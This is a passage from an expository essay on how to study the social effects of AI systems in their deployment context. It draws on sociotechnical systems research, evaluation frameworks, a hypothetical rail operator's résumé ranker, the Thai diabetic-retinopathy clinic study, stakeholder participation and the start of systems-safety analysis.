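# Deployment context and user ecology: how to study the wider social effects of AI systems

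## Why a model that passes its tests can still have harmful effects

The wider social effects of an AI system are the changes it causes in the lives of its users and the people around them, and in the institutions and markets they share. Some of these effects come from the model, the trained program that turns an input into an output. The rest depend on who uses it, for what, and under which pressures, and on how everyone concerned adjusts to it. Developers mostly test the model itself, by giving it a fixed set of questions or tasks and scoring the answers. These tests are quick and repeatable, and a bad score can be reason enough to hold a model back. But a good score doesn't show that the model's wider effects will be harmless, for reasons many of which researchers in other fields had worked out decades before chatbots existed.

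### The basic terms, in a hiring example

Suppose a company buys software that ranks job applicants by their résumés. The firm that built the software is the developer, and the company that uses it to fill its vacancies is the deployer. The deployment context consists of the people, tasks, incentives, rules and physical setting in which the ranking happens. Here it includes recruiters with one afternoon to read two hundred applications, a target for filling posts quickly, and discrimination law. The applicants are affected non-users, people whose lives a system changes although they do not operate it, and in this example they bear most of the risk.

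A résumé ranker's first-order effect is the score it gives each résumé, which a test on old applications can check. Second-order effects follow when people act on the scores and adapt to them. Recruiters may stop reading after the twentieth name. Applicants may learn which phrases rank well and rewrite their résumés, until the score measures knowledge of the ranker as much as fitness for the job. Applicants who don't know those phrases then rank lower, even though nothing about them has changed.

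"User ecology" has no settled meaning in the literature. Here it means all the groups that use a system or are affected by it, and how they adapt to it and to one another. For software that scores résumés, recruiters are the intended users. An applicant who gets access to it and scores drafts of a résumé is an unintended user, and a forum where applicants trade tips is a user community. Applicants who never use the software are also part of the ecology. A sociotechnical system is the people, the organisation and the technology considered as one unit, because the outcome depends on how they interact.

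Measuring these effects requires a few more terms. A construct is a clearly defined property an evaluation is meant to measure. One example is over-reliance, as when recruiters accept rankings they would have rejected had they read the résumés. In a field test, ordinary people use the system for realistic purposes. A spillover is the effect of one person's access to a system on someone else's outcome, as when an applicant with an AI writing assistant takes an interview slot that another applicant would have had. Saturation is the share of people in a group who are given access. Spillovers vary with saturation, since the assistant may be a large advantage when only one applicant in fifty has it and none once everybody does.

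### From the coal face to the library

The idea of a sociotechnical system comes from British coal mines after the Second World War. Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, wrote the first paper on the subject in 1951. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled that output in the newly nationalised industry was not keeping pace with mechanisation. Men were leaving for the factories, and absence averaged 20 per cent among those who stayed.

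Their article compared two ways of mining coal. In the older "hand-got" method, small teams worked short coalfaces and did every task themselves. The mechanised longwall method spread men along a much longer face and across three shifts, so that no team saw the whole job. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a podcast episode about the article, describes the consequences: poor morale, quarrels and blame between groups, resistance to the work, and extra layers of management to coordinate what the teams had once coordinated themselves.

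Evidence from Bamforth's old colliery in South Yorkshire suggested that the machines themselves had not done the damage. In a new seam there, the Haighmoor, the men had gone back to small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves, even though the work was more mechanised than when miners dug coal by hand. Trist found low absence, few accidents and high output. The mine could still choose how to organise the work when it used the new technology.

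*Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, quantifies that choice by comparing two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and job roles. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each paid separately for a single main task. On the "composite" face, 41 men shared one pay note and rotated among tasks and shifts.

| | Conventional face | Composite face |
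|---|---|---|
| Absence, share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Face time spent outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output, share of the face's estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

The pay system explains much of the gap. Management paid cuttermen by the yard cut and fillers by the ton filled, so neither group lost anything by leaving a mess for the next shift. The next shift did not object, because management paid it extra to clean up. On the conventional side, about a quarter of working time at the coal face was spent on work that one group had created for another.

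Two coal faces are a small sample, and their coal differed in thickness. The conventional face also had less efficient haulage, which the output figures don't account for. The researchers attributed some of the haulage trouble to the work organisation, because late cycles kept drawing away the men who should have maintained the line. Even so, a bench test of the cutting machine would have given the same result for both faces.

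Half a century later, Nardi and O'Day (1999), in *Information Ecologies*, extended this approach from heavy industry to everyday computing. They define an information ecology as a "system of people, practices, values, and technologies in a particular local environment". Their example is a library, which has books and perhaps computers, but also librarians, story time for small children, and a commitment to access for everyone that shapes its policies. The biological comparison adds the idea of continual change, so an assessment made on the day of installation will go out of date. Nardi and O'Day kept to local settings, where most of the people affected come in person. A ranker can also turn down applicants in other cities who never visit the place where it is used, so a user ecology has to include more people than an information ecology does.

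### Five traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) brought this tradition to machine learning in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Computer scientists learn early to treat a program as a black box, defined by its inputs and outputs, and to ignore everything outside it. Selbst and colleagues argue that this abstraction fails for a property like fairness, because fairness belongs to a hiring process or a court, not to the software within it. They name five ways the abstraction can go wrong.

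The framing trap is leaving part of the relevant system out of the analysis. Courts in the United States use software that scores defendants on their risk of missing a hearing. The software may come with a guarantee that, at given thresholds, treatment of racial groups will differ by no more than a stated percentage. That guarantee depends on the judge following the scores. If she follows them only sometimes, the real disparity may be larger, and if she departs from them more readily for one kind of case, the guarantee may be meaningless.

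A designer who moves a tool into a setting with different needs falls into the portability trap. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Testing the model on other hospitals' records could catch such a failure, but more testing would not help with the formalism trap, which is mistaking a formula for the whole of a contested idea. When ProPublica journalists showed that the COMPAS risk score had unequal error rates across groups, its maker replied that the score was equally accurate for each group. Mathematics cannot settle which definition of fairness to use, because the choice depends on the setting. A résumé screen that wrongly passes someone makes a little extra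 work for the employer, but a wrong rejection ends the applicant's chance. In a criminal court, the worse mistake may be a false alarm, which keeps a person locked up.

The solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best remedy may involve no technology. A jurisdiction that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release those charged with non-violent offences as a rule, and might then not need risk scores for them.

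The ripple effect trap matters most for the study of user ecologies. It is the failure to see that a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the social system it enters. When a court adopts risk scores, a judge who used to decide after a probation officer's recommendation now sees a calculated number before deciding. She may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or resist it as a private company's intrusion into her work. Her habits may change over hundreds of cases, perhaps without her noticing. The court's purposes can shift too. A score used in sentencing predicts who will offend again, which serves the aim of keeping dangerous people away from the public. Lawyers recognise at least six other aims of punishment, including rehabilitation, and the aim with a score may displace them.

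Selbst and colleagues also describe patterns that recur in older research. Groups use new devices in existing conflicts. When two hospitals installed CT scanners, radiologists and technicians struggled over who would run the machine and interpret its results. People also learn to game the measures used to judge them. The COMPAS questionnaire asked how many of a person's friends had been arrested, and a defendant has an obvious reason to understate the number. If defendants do, a model fitted to honest answers becomes less accurate even though its code hasn't changed. A tool can also pass to people with other aims. A government might adopt a score to release more defendants, and the next government might use it to detain them.

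The CT scanner case comes from fieldwork, but the dishonest defendant and the change of government are hypothetical. The traps can therefore help a tester decide where to look, but they don't provide an estimate of how often things go wrong, or how badly. Selbst and colleagues accept that no one can model every person around a tool. They ask only for at least one social element in the analysis, and for pilot studies that might show, before full deployment, whether judges follow the recommendations.

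### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) builds a testing scheme on the same insight. It draws on a lesson from safety engineering, that checking each part of a complex system does not amount to checking the system. The scheme sorts evaluations into three layers by what they examine. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical components, the human interaction layer covers people's experience with it, and the systemic impact layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment. Evaluators can work on all three at once.

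False information can be studied at every layer. At the capability layer, an evaluator measures how often the system makes factual errors and whether it does worse in some languages or subjects. These measurements cannot show whether anyone is deceived. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator studies who believes the output and under what conditions, for instance whether labeling synthetic content makes a difference. One set of experiments that Weidinger and colleagues cite found that people believed false stories more readily as video than as text. At the systemic layer, the evaluator studies what happens to public knowledge and trust in shared media once such material circulates widely. These effects depend on fact-checkers and norms of sharing, which no model test includes. In a 2023 incident that involved all three layers, an AI-generated image spread on Twitter, several news outlets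 falsely reported an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly fell.

A better result at the capability layer need not mean less harm. Harm also depends on how many of the model's errors users catch. Suppose a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and wary users catch nine of them, so one gets through. Its successor gets only 4 in 100 wrong, but users have come to trust it and catch half, so two get through. The error rate has fallen by more than half, yet twice as many errors get past users. Experiments with people are needed to test whether users really become less careful in this way, and whether they fail to turn a model's medical knowledge into better decisions. Widespread use can also cause harm that no test with a single recruiter would reveal. If a thousand employers use the same model to rank applicants, they can all make the same mistake about the same person.

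Most evaluations are still done at the capability layer. Weidinger and colleagues collected every evaluation of the social and ethical risks of generative AI that they knew of up to 10 October 2023, and found few that examined human interaction or systemic impact. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reality Check* that benchmarking, which scores a model on a static dataset, was still the default method, and that most benchmarks for generative AI consisted of single questions with single answers. They thought benchmarking's biggest weakness was probably that it cannot account for how people interpret output and act on it.

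Their position paper has no new count, so the 2023 survey remains the firmer evidence for the size of the gap, although it is three years old. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) is a more recent sign of the gap. In November 2026 it announced a new research organisation that plans, among other things, to measure specific benefits and harms from AI adoption.

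### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety are meaningless until a context is specified. One of their examples is phishing, in which a fraudulent email lures its reader into opening a harmful link. The email's text may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model drafting the text has no access to, so a model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, where email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses already operate.

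The argument is narrower than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are mainly discussing misuse. They claim less for bias and accidents, and they set aside over-reliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they grant that studying models makes sense. They also allow exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. The case for studying a résumé ranker in its setting therefore rests much more on the work of Selbst and Weidinger than on the phishing example. The latest position of Kapoor and colleagues is also milder in tone. They favour a broad portfolio of defences in which alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, is one part and the resilience of society becomes central. They call advanced AI transformative, and they look beyond the model because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available.

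The case for safety at the level of the model gets stronger as models become more capable. In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make the extreme version of this case. They argue that AI progress can continue past human level, and that a system far above that level would very likely pursue goals, very likely the wrong ones, and would be lethally dangerous to build. If every step holds, the danger exists before any deployer has chosen a use for the system, and studies of recruiters or judges have no bearing on it. The main question is whether such a system would still face the human and organisational bottlenecks that, according to Kapoor and colleagues, set the pace of social change, and observing today's deployments cannot settle it.

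Hacking is a more immediate case. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework, in one of its models. The phishing argument is somewhat weaker here because it relies on the model being given only a harmless fragment of the attack. A model that carries out an attack from start to finish has information about nearly all of it, though perhaps not about whether the target's owner has given permission. Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves proposed using red teaming, the deliberate search for ways to misuse a model, to give early warning of such abilities.

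A developer can also withdraw a model from every customer at once, while thousands of deployers would each have to act separately. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and that within hours the company had disabled them for every customer. Persuading customers one at a time could not have been as fast. However, customers outside the scope of the order lost access too, and a developer cannot disable a model that people have already downloaded. The developer must also be willing and equipped to judge its own models, and Bilge cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for doing so.

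Studies of context are also slow. Researchers observed the composite coal face for 65 weeks. Weidinger and colleagues warn that some harms to users may appear only after long exposure, and that the direct effects on society may stay unknown until after deployment, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Evidence that arrives this late helps only with harms that people can undo.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that it takes care to tell which. This is probably the right answer to the dispute. The safeguards for the risks above divide roughly as follows.

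| Risk | What a test of the model can establish | What depends on the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Whether the model will produce them, which is most of the problem | Little |
| Superintelligence with the wrong goals | The core of the danger, if anyone could measure goals reliably | Little, if Bensinger and colleagues are right |
| Advanced hacking | Whether the model can complete an attack | Who has access, and how well targets defend themselves |
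| Phishing | How persuasive the text is | Whether the link is malicious, and whether filters stop it |
| False information | How often the model errs | Whether people notice, believe and spread the errors |
| Unfair hiring | How scores differ between groups on past applications | What recruiters do with the scores, and how applicants adapt |

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences in the setting impose burdens too, and that much of the burden falls on people who did nothing to create the risk, such as everyone who must now learn that a realistic photograph proves nothing. The résumé ranker can at least be studied slowly, because its harm builds up over many vacancies and an employer can suspend the tool, although that comes too late for the applicants it has already turned away. Study in the setting is also hard to replace, because the recruiters' habits and the applicants' countermeasures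 develop only once the ranker is in use.

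## Describing the setting and finding everyone who is affected

An employer that wants to study a résumé ranker in its setting must first describe the setting. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) sets out a procedure for this, called context specification. It means finding out what matters to people in a particular setting and turning that into constructs an evaluator can observe, before anyone chooses a test or a metric.

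Evaluators who don't describe the setting can easily credit a model with a result that had another cause. If vacancies fill faster after recruiters start using a model to rank applicants, the reason may be that the recruiters were given a new target. Evaluators may also settle for a convenient measure, such as the share of rankings that recruiters accept, without asking what a high or low value would mean.

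### From a manager's worry to a construct

Holmes and colleagues work through an invented case. A publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees wants help hiring operations controllers, who keep trains running safely and deal with disruption. It recruits across 20 regions, has many applicants, and needs to hire quickly. The system it is considering ranks applicants, scores each one on predicted job success, and includes a chatbot that HR staff can ask about candidates.

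The evaluator starts with the system's purpose and then asks what else people are likely to do with it. For a hiring tool, for example, the vendor promises faster and more consistent shortlisting, and the operator plans to use it only before interviews, to rank applicants and support the HR screeners. But HR staff also use the tool's chatbot during hiring meetings, where its summary may shape a discussion among people who have not read the application, an effect that testing only the rankings would miss.

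The next step is to map the workflow, including every point at which a person makes a decision. Here, a screener can accept a ranking, override it or refer it to someone else. The map should also show what pushes her towards one choice. She has many applications to review, little time and little understanding of how the system works, and her colleagues are getting used to trusting the top-ranked applicants.

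Incentives like these can undermine a tool that works as designed. Speakers at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) gave several examples. One call centre automated its easy calls, which left staff with hard ones all day and raised their stress. Surgical trainees using an AI-based training system were so afraid of having their mistakes recorded that they performed unnaturally.

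The evaluator then lists the people involved and asks them what matters. In the rail case, Holmes and colleagues match these people's concerns to four constructs: productivity (whether the tool saves time or creates rework), over-reliance (whether employees are relying on it and losing skills), accountability (whether it shifts liability onto frontline workers), and fairness and equity (who gains from it and who faces new risks).

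An evaluator who names a risk such as "over-reliance" also has to say what would count as evidence of it. If screeners override 2 per cent of rankings, the ranker could be excellent, or the screeners may not be reading the applications. If colleagues who read a sample of the same applications without seeing the scores disagree with the ranker on 15 per cent of them, the screeners are probably deferring to it. Some of the gap will be ordinary disagreement between readers, so two colleagues should read each sampled application independently to measure it.

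The last step is to write down what nobody knows. The operator doesn't know how often or in which direction screeners override the system, or whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application. It also doesn't know whether anyone records overrides. If nobody does, it will have to start logging them before it can learn anything about over-reliance from a pilot.

All of this goes into a context brief, the main product of the procedure. The brief describes the people, the likely uses, the constraints, and the decisions that the evaluation should inform, such as whether to go ahead with a pilot. It traces plausible routes from the system's behaviour to its effects, and links each concern to a construct and to observable signs of it. It also separates questions that can be answered with a computer test from those that require watching people at work.

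### The brief's place in a longer evaluation

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a paper in the proceedings of a 2026 conference, describes a six-stage scheme that begins with context specification. The scheme is named after the initials of its stages, and each stage produces a document for the next.

| Stage | Work | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Find out what people in the setting expect and worry about | Context brief |
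| Identify | Turn the constructs into tests and plans for collecting data | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Run the tests with suitable participants | Evaluation execution plan |
| Compare | Relate the results to the constructs | Findings synthesis report |
| Learn | Help people outside the technical team understand and act on the findings | Stakeholder insights brief |
| Extend | Watch for changes once the system is in use | Continuous monitoring plan |

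If nobody raises a concern in the first stage, evaluators probably won't test for it in the second. Monitoring may uncover it later, and under the scheme evaluators then revise the brief, but by then the system is already affecting people.

Schwartz and colleagues also want evaluators to recruit people who do not use AI and to give their answers extra weight. If such people make up 40 per cent of a workforce but only 10 per cent of the volunteers, each of their answers should count six times as much as an AI user's to restore their share. This corrects for volunteers' enthusiasm for AI, but it does not bring in people who are affected by a system without using it. A rejected applicant, for example, may use a chatbot every day and still have no say over the operator's ranking system.

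The method is slower and more expensive than running benchmarks, and Schwartz and colleagues accept that many teams could not sustain it alone. Neither publication tests it in a real organisation. The rail operator is hypothetical, and CIRCLE's running example is an imagined classroom chatbot. The method is sensible, but it is still unclear whether it leads to better decisions.

### People missing from the list of users

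The rail example itself leaves out passengers, and none of its steps involve asking candidates anything, although Holmes and colleagues name candidates as an affected group. The operator interviews HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders, and the sample brief lists only HR screeners, a hiring manager and an operations representative.

A list of an AI system's intended users can leave out people the system affects. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024) draws on interviews about 11 AI projects, nearly all procured by government bodies. The intended users were policy-makers or municipal social workers in ten of the projects and teachers in the other. A list of those users would leave out pupils, as well as residents affected by social workers' decisions.

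Value sensitive design, a method for considering human values throughout the design of a technology, was created to catch such omissions. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning distinguish direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected without interacting with either. They give the example of computerised medical records, whose designers often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but paid too little attention to patients' privacy.

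One of their case studies shows what researchers can learn by asking indirect stakeholders. The researchers wanted to know whether a live view of a plaza, shown on a large screen, would do office workers as much good as a window. They realised that people crossing the plaza would appear on the screen without knowing it, so they surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. More women than men were worried about the invasion of privacy, and this was true whether the picture went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and whether one person saw it or millions.

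The researchers also asked the people who had watched the screen some of the same questions. Men in the plaza were more concerned about the display of people's images than men in the office were, while women's answers did not differ between the two places. If the team had asked only the office workers, it would have underestimated how concerned the men in the plaza were.

Researchers in human-computer interaction call people in this position "usees", a term Baumer (2015) used as the title of a short paper. In *Post-Userism*, Baumer and Brubaker explain how designers come to overlook them. On a photo-sharing site, a person in someone else's picture can comment on it, remove a tag or ask for the picture's removal only if she has an account, so the design provides for her only if she becomes a user. They also cite research showing that searches for stereotypically African-American names were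 more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. When an employer searches for a job applicant's name, the employer and the advertiser are both arguably users, but the applicant is not.

The rail applicants are in much the same position. They have no account on the ranking tool, so they cannot see or correct what the chatbot says about them unless the operator gives them another way to do so.

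People who never apply are even harder to find. Baumer, Ames and colleagues, in *Why study technology non-use?*, point out that non-use is awkward to study because it looks like an absence. Someone who decides not to apply after hearing that software screens the applications leaves no trace in the operator's records. Sweidan and Ejercito (2022), in *Non-user*, distinguish this voluntary non-use from involuntary non-use, where people lack a connection, permission or skills. Someone who chooses not to apply might want a human to read the applications, while someone who can't complete the online form, an involuntary non-user, might want a telephone number.

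These searches could go on forever because, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge, for some designs everyone is an indirect stakeholder of some sort. Their rule of thumb is to give priority to people who are strongly affected, such as the rail operator's rejected applicants, and to large groups that are somewhat affected, such as its passengers.

The rule still leaves the choice to the researcher. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) objects to this because unexamined intuitions about whom to include have done severe harm, often to communities that were already marginalised. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that no formula can settle whom to include, and suggests asking who has little say in the design, who is most likely to be harmed now or later, and who might benefit without anyone having planned it. Evaluators can also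 write down which groups they considered and left out, and why, so that others can challenge the decision.

The table below applies this to the rail operator. The constructs of productivity, over-reliance, accountability and fairness come from Holmes and colleagues, and the rest of the table extends their example.

| Group | Concern | Construct | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR screeners | The tool makes more work than it saves | Productivity | Hours per vacancy, including time spent checking the tool |
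| Senior managers | Screeners defer to the tool and lose their judgement | Over-reliance | Rankings accepted that independent readers would reject |
| Frontline staff | They take the blame for the tool's mistakes | Accountability | Who has to answer for a poor appointment, and whether that person could have overruled the tool |
| Rejected applicants | The tool marked them down for reasons unrelated to the job | Fairness | Rejection rates among similarly qualified people from different groups |
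| Rejected applicants | Nobody will look at a mistaken rejection again | Contestability | How many people ask for a review, and how many decisions change |
| Current controllers | New colleagues need more help, or posts stay empty | Workload | Overtime, and hours spent supporting new staff |
| Passengers | Controllers who rank well may handle disruption badly | Reliability and safety of the service | How well new controllers do in simulated disruptions |

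The passengers' row needs an indirect measure. Railway delays are closer to what passengers care about, but they also depend on weather, track and rolling stock, and a few new controllers would hardly change the total. A simulated disruption tests the controllers' own skill before a bad appointment has stranded any passengers.

One person can belong to several of these groups. A controller who applies for a post in another region is both a current employee and an applicant, and probably also travels by train. When an interviewer asks her about the ranker, her answer may depend on which of these roles she has in mind.

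### What people will say and what only a visit reveals

Holmes and colleagues distinguish explicit knowledge, which an organisation has written down, from tacit knowledge, which its people have but haven't written down. A language model can summarise policies, logs and job advertisements much faster than a person can, and can suggest topics to ask about. But discovering incentives, workarounds and time pressure usually requires direct contact with people in the organisation. The written record is also often incomplete or out of date. If the written procedure is for screeners to read every application, the model's summary will probably repeat that even if they don't.

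Holmes and colleagues would let a language model stand in for people an organisation cannot reach directly. This is reasonable for drafting questions but risky for answering them. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) offers a good precedent. Its researchers worked out at their desks which parties an AI design tool might affect and where those parties' values might clash, then used the result to prepare interviews and did not count it as evidence.

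Interviews are a good way to learn people's reasons. Friedman and colleagues recommend asking "Why?" more than once. Their example is an older person who dislikes a home video system. She might first say that she is happy for her family to know she has visitors, but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. When asked why again, she might explain that she could have a new friend who is none of their business. A system that showed she had visitors without identifying them might suit her, but her first answer alone would not have explained why that mattered. Friedman and colleagues also advise asking about concrete situations, since people struggle to define something like privacy when asked directly. For example, a rail screener could talk through her last five decisions.

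Workshops bring out disagreements between groups, for instance when a manager believes screeners are free to override the ranking and the screeners believe they are not. They work less well where people are afraid to speak. At the National Academies workshop, the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson listed oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative among the reasons people keep quiet about safety. An evaluator who suspects that screeners are afraid to speak should interview them separately before the workshop.

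Site visits also reveal details that people in the setting have stopped noticing or never thought relevant. A visitor can see whether a screener opens the application or the summary first, which the screener may not remember accurately. Visits take time and cover few places, and people may behave differently while someone is watching. Visits are most valuable when the designers have never worked in the setting.

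### The eye clinics in Thailand

The best-known example is a study of a Google model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The model was over 90 per cent accurate on stored photographs, about as good as a specialist, and could give a result within minutes. Clinics in Thailand had been sending photographs to distant specialists and waiting weeks for an answer. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), by Emma Beede and colleagues at Google, describes what happened when eleven of those clinics began using the model.

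The first problem was lighting, because good photographs of the retina need a dark room and only two of the eleven clinics had a screening room they could darken. The designers had set the system to reject poor photographs to avoid mistaken diagnoses, and in the first six months it rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 images. Nurses were frustrated when it rejected images they thought they could read.

The clinics also had to upload each photograph, and some had slow internet connections. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

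Nobody could have learned from the photographs that travel would be a problem. Under the study's rules, a patient whose photograph the system rejected had to see an eye specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day's lost pay. Some nurses thought this hardship unnecessary and discouraged patients from taking part. The designers had set a strict threshold for photograph quality to protect patients from errors, but as a result the system did not screen some patients.

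Eleven clinics are too few to show how common these problems are elsewhere, and the study covered only the system's early months. The study led Google to revise the rules so that specialists reviewed rejected photographs before anyone asked the patient to travel. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) then reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 7,651 patients at nine sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The model caught 91 per cent of sight-threatening cases, while retina specialists reading the same images caught 85 per cent, with about the same rate of false alarms.

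Brant and colleagues (2025) studied a later deployment at 45 sites in southern India. In a random sample of 4,537 patients, the model caught 97 per cent of the most severe cases among those with usable photographs, but about 13 per cent of the photographs were not usable. The model's accuracy therefore held up well in ordinary clinics, despite the early trouble in Thailand, but good photographs were still difficult to get years later and in another country.

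### Participation and its critics

The Thai nurses knew about the dark rooms and the long journeys before the model arrived. Such knowledge is the practical reason for participation, in which people who will use a system or live with its effects help to shape or assess it. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes cases in search engines, rating sites and translation systems where ordinary users spotted harmful behaviour that expert auditors had missed. Much of this behaviour affected people already using the systems after release. These cases support asking users early, but they offer less evidence about people who never see the output. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of ways for the most affected communities to take part as one of the field's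 significant gaps.

Critics reply that organisations can consult people without giving them any influence. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), a study of American city planning, classed consultation as tokenism when nothing obliges officials to act on what they hear. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Sloane, Moss and colleagues, extended this criticism to AI and warned of "participation-washing".

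The rail operator could easily fall into this kind of tokenism. If it has already signed a five-year contract for a ranker, asking applicants whether it should use one is a formality. A context brief can make tokenism easier to detect because it lists the decisions that are still open. The operator could publish that list before it consults anyone, and afterwards say which decisions changed. This is especially important where a law requires the deployer to assess effects on people's rights, since a consultation held to complete a form is unlikely to change anything.

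Another complaint is that participation is work that organisations seldom pay for. Sloane and colleagues observe that people already improve machine learning systems without pay, for instance by solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. A rejected job applicant who spends two hours explaining what went wrong is doing a consultant's work and should be paid for it. An applicant who is still being considered may feel unable to refuse the company that is deciding whether to hire her, and payment does not solve that problem. The operator should wait until it has made its decision, and preferably have someone outside HR make the request.

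It is much harder to say who may speak for people who are absent. For children and some elderly people, Friedman and colleagues recommended representatives from the affected group or, failing that, advocates. At the National Academies workshop, Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society suggested turning to unions and professional organisations for a clearer view of what workers need. A union could speak well for current controllers, but its ability to speak for outside applicants would be doubtful, because they may be competing with its members for the same posts.

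One member of an affected group may not represent the group's views. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023) asked residents of the county, which includes Pittsburgh, whether governments should use algorithms in various services. For criminal justice, 17 to 21 per cent of respondents in the non-White groups strongly disagreed, compared with 7 per cent of White respondents. A panel that reflected only the average resident would hide that difference. But about four in five non-White respondents did not strongly disagree, so one panel member who strongly disagreed would not represent the rest.

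The operator probably needs both a survey and an advocate for passengers, most of whom have never thought about how it hires controllers. The survey can estimate how opinion divides, and the advocate can follow a technical argument through months of meetings and notice when a promise has been dropped. Rejected applicants have less need of an intermediary, because the operator has their addresses and can ask them. To reach people who never applied, it would have to look outside its own records, for example at job centres and technical colleges.

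## Tracing how harm could arise before release

Once the rail operator knows whom its ranking tool would affect and what those people care about, it can work out how the tool might harm them. The best time to do this is before it signs a contract, while it can still change the design or decide not to buy. Listing the system's parts and asking how each could fail is a useful start, but it misses the harm that parts can cause in combination even when each works as designed.

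The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from Washington state, where ferries carry cars between islands. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The devices and the ferries all worked as intended, but the motion of the ferries set off the devices, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks hauled the cars ashore.

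NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed for a similar reason. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also normally gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements, so the software cut the engines 40 metres up.

Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, distinguish unreliable systems from unsafe ones. A ranker that is offline every Monday is unreliable but mostly disrupts the operator's schedule, while one that is always online and consistently favours the wrong skills is reliable and may be unsafe. Falzone and Treynor Sloss of Google applied this distinction to their own work in a 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association. Google's reliability engineers had spent fifteen years trying to make systems behave as designed, and now they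 also had to ask whether the design was correct.

### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built a theory of accidents around such cases in the early 2000s. In her view, safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how parts interact and no part has it alone. For example, if every airline chose its own times and routes, too many aircraft might arrive at Heathrow at five o'clock, even if each was in perfect condition. Air traffic control prevents this by limiting what the airlines can do.

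In this theory, a controller is any person, organisation or program that constrains the behaviour of something else, called the controlled process. The controller issues control actions and receives feedback on their results. It uses this feedback to form a process model, which is its picture of the current state of things. A person's process model consists of beliefs, and a program's consists of stored values. If the process model is wrong, the controller can cause harm even when it follows its rules correctly.

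Errors caused by missing feedback can look like carelessness. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. The simulator didn't reproduce the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots went on pressing the brakes. The best remedy was to add the dip to the software, rather than train the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

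The rail screeners have a similar gap in their feedback. They may hear about a poor appointment, but they never learn how well a rejected applicant would have done, so nothing corrects them if they trust the ranking too much.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

Leveson and Thomas turned the theory into a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and write scenarios that explain them. Holmes and colleagues describe the rail operator's workflow but do not apply STPA to it, so the analysis below is an illustration.

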